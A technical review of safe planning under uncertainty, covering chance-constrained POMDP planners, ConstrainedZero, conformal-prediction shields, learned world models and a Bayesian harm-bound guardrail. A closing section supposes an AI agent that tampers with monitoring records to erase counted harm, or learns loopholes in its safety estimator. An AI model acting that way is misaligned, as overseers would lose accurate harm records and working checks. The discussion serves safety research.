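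It is harder to show that two planners collide equally often, because that takes many trials. If each planner had 50 trials and collided in about a quarter of them, for example, the difference between their collision rates would have a margin of error of roughly 17 percentage points. Similar collision counts would then rule out a dramatic loss of safety, but one planner could still be noticeably more dangerous than the other.

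### How fair the comparisons were

Zhitnikov and Indelman designed the algorithms, chose the problems and ran all these tests themselves. This is normal for a new method, but several of their choices in 2025 favoured their method. They set the baseline's cost limit to zero, the hardest case for a Lagrangian planner. Their account of the experiments doesn't mention tuning the multiplier's starting value or step size, which could largely determine what the baseline does with only 15 queries.

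The planners also used different rollouts. The new planner's checked each action for safety one step ahead, while the baseline's varied by problem. Switching off rollouts in PushBox2D reduced the robot's successful trials from 16 to none, so this difference could explain part of the gap between the planners in the other problems, including the vacuum's much higher reward.

The same number of tree queries can take different amounts of computing time. In PushBox2D, the safe rollout simulated up to ten readings for each action it considered, and each reading required a belief update with all the particles. One query could therefore take much longer than a query with a simple rollout. Comparing planners by number of queries doesn't show which would do better on a robot that has one second to decide.

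The simulations also compared a narrow range of methods. Zhitnikov and Indelman discuss shields, the learned planner ConstrainedZero and the recursively constrained method of Ho and colleagues, but they did not run any of them. The recursively constrained method would have been a particularly useful comparison because it also enforces its limit at every future belief, although it would first have needed to be extended to continuous spaces.

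All the experiments took place in simulation. Zhitnikov and Indelman detail the motion and sensor models of each problem and mention no deliberate difference between the planner's model and the simulated world. The robot's noise stayed within known bounds, and in PushBox2D the contact sensor made no errors. With a real vacuum cleaner, a wheel could slip more than the model allows, or someone could move a chair. The planner could then delete every action that is dangerous under its belief and still drive the robot into the unsafe area.

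## When the estimate of danger is learned or wrong

A planner can apply its safety test correctly and still choose a dangerous action if its estimate of the danger is too low. This can happen because of a wrong model, a poor approximation of the belief, an incomplete failure set, or an error in something the planner has learned. The yard robot could make any of these errors, and they need different remedies.

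Suppose it has rained and the long path now ends in the strip with probability 0.2, but the robot's model still uses 0.02. After a bump, the robot's belief has a safety score of 0.86, so it passes the threshold $\delta = 0.85$. With the correct model, the score would be 0.33. More particles and a longer search would not help, because they only bring the planner closer to the result implied by the wrong model.

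Even with a correct model, the belief can poorly approximate what the model implies. For example, 50 particles might all miss the strip. Adding particles reduces this error, so it is the easiest to fix if the robot has time to process them.

An incomplete failure set is harder to notice. If nobody listed the yard's open manhole as a failure, a belief that the robot is certainly in the manhole gets a perfect safety score, because the planner correctly calculates that the probability of a listed failure is zero.

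Finally, a planner may replace part of its calculation with a prediction from a neural network. The network may be accurate for beliefs like those in its training data and badly wrong for others. Unlike the particle error, the network's error doesn't necessarily shrink when the planner has more time.

### A network that predicts failure

A chance constraint covers the whole mission, but a search tree covers only a few steps, so ConstrainedZero, the planner by Moss and colleagues, uses a network to estimate the risk beyond the tree. The network receives a summary of the belief, which in the simplest test problem is the mean and standard deviation of the particles. It returns an expected reward, a probability for each action and a probability of failure.

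The training data come from simulated runs in which the planner searches at every step. Each step $t$ gets a label $e_t$, which is 1 if the run enters the failure set at that step or later and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises the loss

$$-e_t \ln p_t - (1 - e_t) \ln(1 - p_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted failure probability. On average, this loss is lowest when $p_t$ equals the actual share of failures among runs that pass through beliefs with the same summary. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which produce new training data, and the cycle repeats.

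A safe belief and a dangerous one can have the same summary. For example, a belief split between two distant places can have the same mean and standard deviation as a belief spread around the point halfway between them. If there is a pit at that point, the second belief may be dangerous while the first is safe, but the network has to give both the same failure probability.

### A limit that moves

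During the search, ConstrainedZero keeps a running average $F(b, a)$ of the estimated failure probability for each action. It could simply exclude every action for which this exceeds the target $\Delta_0$, but then it might have no action left. So each belief gets its own limit $\Delta(b)$, which starts at the target and changes after each update of an action's estimate:

$$\Delta(b) \leftarrow \Delta(b) + \eta\,(\text{err} - \Delta_0), \qquad \text{err} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F(b, a) > \Delta(b), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

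The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the limit moves. The planner also keeps $\Delta(b)$ between the lowest and highest estimates among the actions it has tried, so at least one action always qualifies. It selects actions using the larger of $\Delta(b)$ and $\Delta_0$, so the limit it applies can be looser than the target but never stricter.

Suppose the yard robot can't wait and has a target of 0.01. Neither path meets the target, so the limit has to rise to at least 0.02, which makes the long path available. This gives the planner a fallback that it wouldn't have under a fixed limit, but the fallback exceeds the target.

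Moss and colleagues adapted this rule from *adaptive conformal inference*, a method that Gibbs and Candès published in 2021 for predicting a series of values. A forecaster gives a range for the next value, observes the value, then widens the next range after a miss or narrows it slightly after a hit. In the long run, the share of misses approaches a chosen target, whatever process generates the data.

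ConstrainedZero's search has no such observations. Its rule determines "error" by comparing the tree's own estimate with the tree's own limit. If the estimate is 0.001 for an action whose real risk is 0.3, the rule registers no error. If the estimate is above the limit, the rule raises the limit and so allows more risk. This adjustment keeps actions available, but it can't correct a wrong estimate. Failures correct the network only through its training labels, and those failures happen in a simulator.

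### How well it met its targets

Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three simulated problems. In their version of the light–dark problem, an agent has to find out where it is and then stop within 1 unit of the origin. Stopping anywhere else is a failure. In the second problem, an aircraft climbs or descends to avoid another. In the third, an operator injects carbon dioxide underground, and any leak is a failure. The target failure probability was 1% in the first two problems and 5% in the third.

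The table gives the share of failed runs out of 100, with the average return in brackets.

| Version | Light–dark | Aircraft | Carbon storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 1% (13.1) | 0% (−0.74) | 5% (2.6) |
| Fixed limit instead of a moving one | 66% (27.5) | 3% (−1.00) | 69% (6.2) |
| Search without the network | 1% (1.9) | 32% (0.00) | 100% (6.9) |
| Learned policy without search | 1% (12.9) | 0% (−0.86) | 6% (2.5) |
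| Learned failure estimate alone, one step ahead | 80% (0.05) | 0% (−1.62) | 0% (0.00) |

The full planner matched all three targets, though 100 runs are too few to confirm a 1% failure rate. After one failure in 100, the true rate could still be around 5%.

Surprisingly, a fixed limit led to far more failures, even though it sounds stricter. Moss and colleagues argue that a fixed constraint ignores the outcomes of the planner's actions. Another possible explanation is the printed selection rule, which multiplies an action's score by zero if the action exceeds the limit. If every action exceeds it, all scores are equal and the choice is arbitrary. This could happen often early in training, when the network's estimates are poor.

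The last row shows the risk of learned estimates most clearly. In the light–dark problem, an agent that relied only on the predicted failure probability failed in 80% of runs. One likely reason is that the training runs followed a different policy, so this agent reached beliefs that were rare in the network's training data.

ConstrainedZero extends BetaZero, a penalty-based planner. Moss and colleagues tried penalties from 10 to 1,000 in BetaZero, but none did as well as ConstrainedZero in the light–dark problem. ConstrainedZero needs no penalty, but its step size $\eta$ needs tuning. Larger values produced higher returns and riskier behaviour. The published results use $\eta = 0.00001$, chosen for its stability.

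### What the objections amount to

Zhitnikov and Indelman object that ConstrainedZero's network learns from simulated data, so nobody knows how large its error would be on a real robot. They add that it is unclear how complex the network must be to reach zero training loss, and that a complex network may be slow.

The gap between simulation and reality is a serious problem, but it also affects their own planner, which simulates futures from a model. ConstrainedZero has an additional source of error in its network, and Moss and colleagues give no bound on that error. The search refines the network's estimates and can correct them where the tree reaches far enough, but the estimates at the edge of the tree still come from the network.

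Zero training loss is the wrong standard because the outcomes are random. If runs from some belief fail 10% of the time, a network that predicts exactly 0.1 still has an average loss of about 0.33. Speed was probably not a problem in these tests, since the largest network had internal layers only 128 units wide, but a robot that had to summarise camera images might need a much larger network.

Zhitnikov and Indelman can guarantee that every belief in the current tree passes the test, but the tree ends after a few steps and may contain no acceptable action. ConstrainedZero estimates the risk for the rest of the mission and always returns an action, but that action's estimated risk may exceed the target.

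### Learning from errors the robot can see

Predictions of where people will walk are easier to check than predictions of failure, because the robot soon sees where the people went. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* builds a shield for a robot among pedestrians by applying the conformal method to the observed errors, as the method's inventors intended.

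A neural network predicts each pedestrian's position up to three steps ahead. Since any such prediction may be wrong, the planner draws a circle around it. To choose the radius, it takes the last $K$ prediction errors, sorts them, and uses the one at position

$$\lceil (K + 1)(1 - \lambda_t) \rceil$$

from the smallest. If the next error is larger than the radius, the prediction counts as a miss, and the planner updates

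$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\beta - \text{miss}_t),$$

where $\beta$ is the permitted share of misses and $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 or 0. A miss lowers $\lambda$, which eventually makes the circles larger. In the paper's worked example, with $K = 30$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the radius is 0.736 grid cells for a prediction one step ahead and 1.329 for two steps.

The shield treats a cell as unsafe if its distance from a pedestrian's predicted position is within the circle's radius plus a safety buffer. It then works backwards from the third step to find the belief supports from which the robot can avoid unsafe cells, and POMCP prunes any action that leads outside them. The shield therefore allows for some error in the pedestrians' predicted positions but none in the robot's own position.

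The guarantee follows from adding up $T$ updates:

$$\frac{\text{misses}}{T} = \beta + \frac{\lambda_0 - \lambda_T}{\eta\,T} \le \beta + \frac{\lambda_0 + \eta}{\eta\,T}.$$

The inequality holds because $\lambda$ can't fall below $-\eta$. When $\lambda$ is negative, the circle is infinitely large, so there are no more misses until $\lambda$ is no longer negative. The last term goes to zero as $T$ grows, so a robot that always stays outside the circles is at a safe distance for at least a fraction $1 - \beta$ of the time in the long run.

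A single run has much weaker protection. With the published step size of 0.0008 and $\lambda_0 = 0.05$, the last term is about $63.5/T$. It falls to 0.05 after around 1,270 updates, but after 60 it is still above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound also covers only the average over the run, so the misses could all come in the densest part of the crowd. The theorem also assumes that the robot always has an action that stays outside the circles, which may be false if people surround it.

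In the tests, pedestrians followed paths recorded in three real places, so they could not react to the robot. The permitted share was 5%. The table shows results for the largest crowd in each place, averaged over 100 runs.

| Place | Pedestrians | Time at a safe distance, no shield | Shield without circles | Shield with circles | Travel time, no shield | Travel time, shield with circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
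| ETH | 65 | 87.2% | 94.3% | 96.7% | 21.2 s | 22.6 s |
| Hotel | 55 | 92.1% | 95.7% | 98.2% | 20.2 s | 20.3 s |
| GC | 200 | 89.5% | 93.1% | 95.1% | 39.6 s | 74.3 s |

The full shield kept the average above 95% in all nine combinations of place and crowd size, while the shield without circles did so in four. In the densest crowd, the robot took almost twice as long to arrive. Computing time rose slightly, from 0.28 to 0.35 seconds per planning step.

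The robot's closest approach to a pedestrian in that crowd averaged 0.25, while the required buffer was 0.5 grid cells. If both figures use the same unit, the robot came too close at least once in a typical run. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, but a designer would be badly mistaken to read "95% safe" as a 95% chance of a run without any violation.

### Planning in a learned model of the world

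The pedestrian shield learns how people move but assumes the robot's own dynamics are known. A planner can also learn those dynamics, along with the rewards and the danger, from a log of earlier runs. Such a *world model* lets an agent plan without trying dangerous actions, but it can be wrong in more ways.

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, notes that optimisers seek out inputs for which a learned model wrongly predicts high reward or complete safety. Suppose, for example, that 20 actions each have a real risk of 0.2, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the limit on estimated risk is 0.05, each action has only a 7% chance of passing by mistake, but the chance that at least one passes is about 75%, so a planner that takes any action that passes will probably take a dangerous one.

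In Younger's method, a network compresses each observation into 32 numbers, and other networks predict how these numbers change, what reward follows and how far the robot is from the nearest hazard. Subtracting a safety margin from the predicted distance gives a number $h$. The planner requires

$$h(z_{k+1}) \ge 0.95\,h(z_k)$$

at every step, where $z_k$ is the compressed state. The robot may thus use up at most 5% of its remaining distance in one step. To find a plan, the method starts from one found by random sampling, replaces the networks by straight-line approximations near that plan, solves the easier problem, and repeats.

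If this process converges with every constraint met, the method *certifies* the plan. A certified plan is approximately safe at every step in the learned model, and no small change to it would improve it there. Several assumptions carry this result over to the real task:

- The log contains both safe steps and violations.
- A single observation contains everything relevant about the state.
- From every starting state, some policy avoids failure with probability one.
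- The set of possible actions is convex and bounded, and includes its boundary.
- Each observation includes a measurement of the distance to the nearest hazard.

The convergence argument also requires networks whose outputs and slopes change gradually, a property the method enforces during training. The assumption about single observations removes most of the difficulty of partial observability, since the planner needs no belief. Younger acknowledges that even with all these assumptions, the planner enforces safety in the learned model and not in the environment.

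In tests, a simulated robot had to reach goals among hazards, and each episode ended at the first violation. On the easier of two tasks, with no safety margin, the planner certified 97% of its plans as safe, yet 57% of episodes ended in a violation. With a margin of half a metre, it certified only 58% of its plans, but violations fell to 7%. On the harder task, a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres reduced violations from 37% to 13%, but half a metre raised them to 43%, apparently because it left too few safe plans.

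In the main comparison, 21% of episodes ended in a violation, compared with 25% for each of two planners that only sampled plans and had the same computing time. The difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when Younger included world models trained with other settings. Each setting had only one trained model, so chance in training could also have affected the results.

The learned distance was more useful as a warning. With a margin of at least 0.1 metres, about 3% of the plans that failed the test in the model were soon followed by a violation, compared with only 0.04% of those that passed. Between 93% and 98% of violations came after a plan that had failed the test. The planner had no fallback action, so it carried out these plans anyway.

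### A bound on harm when the right model is unknown

An agent can also keep several models when it is uncertain which is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose judging each action by the most pessimistic model that is still plausible given the data. They call a possible model a *theory*. Each theory $i$ gives a probability of harm for an action and has a prior probability $P(i)$, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule as it collects data $Z_t$.

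The yard robot might have three theories about the ground after the rain:

| Ground | Probability given the data | Risk on the long path |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Wet | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Icy | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Averaging the risks gives 0.044. A planner that treated the ground's condition as part of the hidden state would calculate the same number, and at a limit of 0.05 it would allow the long path. If the ground is wet, the real risk is four times the limit.

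The cautious test ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. At $\alpha = 0.03$, it keeps "dry" and "wet" but drops "icy", because 0.02 is less than 0.03. The highest risk among the remaining theories is 0.20, so the robot rejects the long path.

**Theorem.** Let $i^*$ be the true theory and $I_t$ the set of theories kept at time $t$. If $\alpha < q\,P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1 - q$, the following holds at every time $t$ and for every action $a$:

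$$P(\text{harm} \mid i^*, Z_t, a) \le \max_{i \in I_t} P(\text{harm} \mid i, Z_t, a).$$

The proof uses the fact that $1/P(i^* \mid Z_t)$ never increases on average as data arrive. The probability that it ever exceeds $1/q$ times its initial value is therefore at most $q$. Otherwise, the probability of the true theory stays at or above $q\,P(i^*)$, which is greater than $\alpha$. The true theory then passes the cut-off, so the maximum is at least the true theory's risk.

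A bound that holds with higher probability has to be more cautious. If the three theories had equal prior probabilities, $\alpha = 0.03$ would give a bound that holds with about 91% probability. For 95%, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.0167, which would bring "icy" back and raise the bound to 0.50.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for data that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. After enough data, the risk under the theory with the highest product of probability and harm is at least the true risk, but they don't show how much data is enough. In the table, "dry" has the highest product, so the robot would get a bound of 0.02 even if the ground were wet. An agent's data are also rarely independent, because its earlier observations influence what it does next.

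Both results assume that the agent can calculate the probabilities exactly and that "harm" means what the designer intended. They also assume that the true theory is among the candidates and has a positive prior probability, so the method protects against a wrong model only if the right one is also a candidate. The limit applies to each action separately, so risks still add up across actions.

### The exploding bandit

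To test the bounds, Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent that repeatedly chooses among ten options. Each option has ten features that are present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features earn a reward. Each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible lists is one theory. The agent prefers options with high expected rewards, but a reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode, so the agent's goal conflicts directly with safety. The agent learns about the hidden list from the rewards it receives, over at most 25 steps.

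A guardrail blocks every option whose estimated risk exceeds a limit, and if it blocks them all, the episode ends without harm. Bengio and colleagues compared their guardrails with one that averages over theories and one that is given the true theory, running 10,000 episodes for each setting. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the cautious guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to one, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the averaging guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

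The useful settings therefore had little or no guarantee. With equal prior probabilities for all 1,024 theories, the theorem guarantees a bound with 95% probability only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.00005, and it guarantees nothing when $\alpha$ is above roughly 0.001. The estimates still exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem requires, but at large $\alpha$ this was mainly true of the less dangerous options. For options with a true risk of 0.5, where an error matters most, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger.

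### What a general agent would need

Bengio and colleagues want such a test to work as a guardrail for powerful AI systems in any situation. For an AI agent that manages a company's email and files, nobody can write down a complete list of theories about the company, its customers and its software, so the guarantee's main assumption would fail. They suggest looking for bounds that need only partial theories, much as people imagine what could go wrong before a risky decision.

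The agent would also need a definition of harm. Nobody can list every harmful email in advance or label enough examples by hand. Bengio and colleagues would let people describe harm in ordinary language and have the agent keep a probability distribution over interpretations. The cautious test would block an action that is harmful under at least one sufficiently plausible interpretation. This makes an incomplete failure set less dangerous if the right interpretation is among those the agent considers.

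Records of harm may fit two different theories, one that harm is what actually hurts someone and another that it is whatever the monitoring system records. Both predict the same data as long as the monitoring works, so no amount of evidence can separate them. An agent that came to rely on the second theory could eliminate what it counts as harm by tampering with the records. With a small enough $\alpha$, the test keeps both theories, and if the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt to tamper.

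These calculations would have to run fast enough to check each action. Bengio and colleagues expect neural networks to estimate the probabilities of theories and find the cautious ones, so the estimates would again be learned and could be wrong. The agent that proposes the actions might learn to find loopholes in the estimator, and they list correcting for the estimator's errors as an open problem. They also list excessive caution, since some theory that fits all the data may still classify a harmless action as harmful. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

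Finally, the agent would need something safe to do when the test blocks every action. An agent that only answers questions can decline to answer, but one that has moved half of a company's files to a new system may do damage whether it continues, stops or tries to undo the move.
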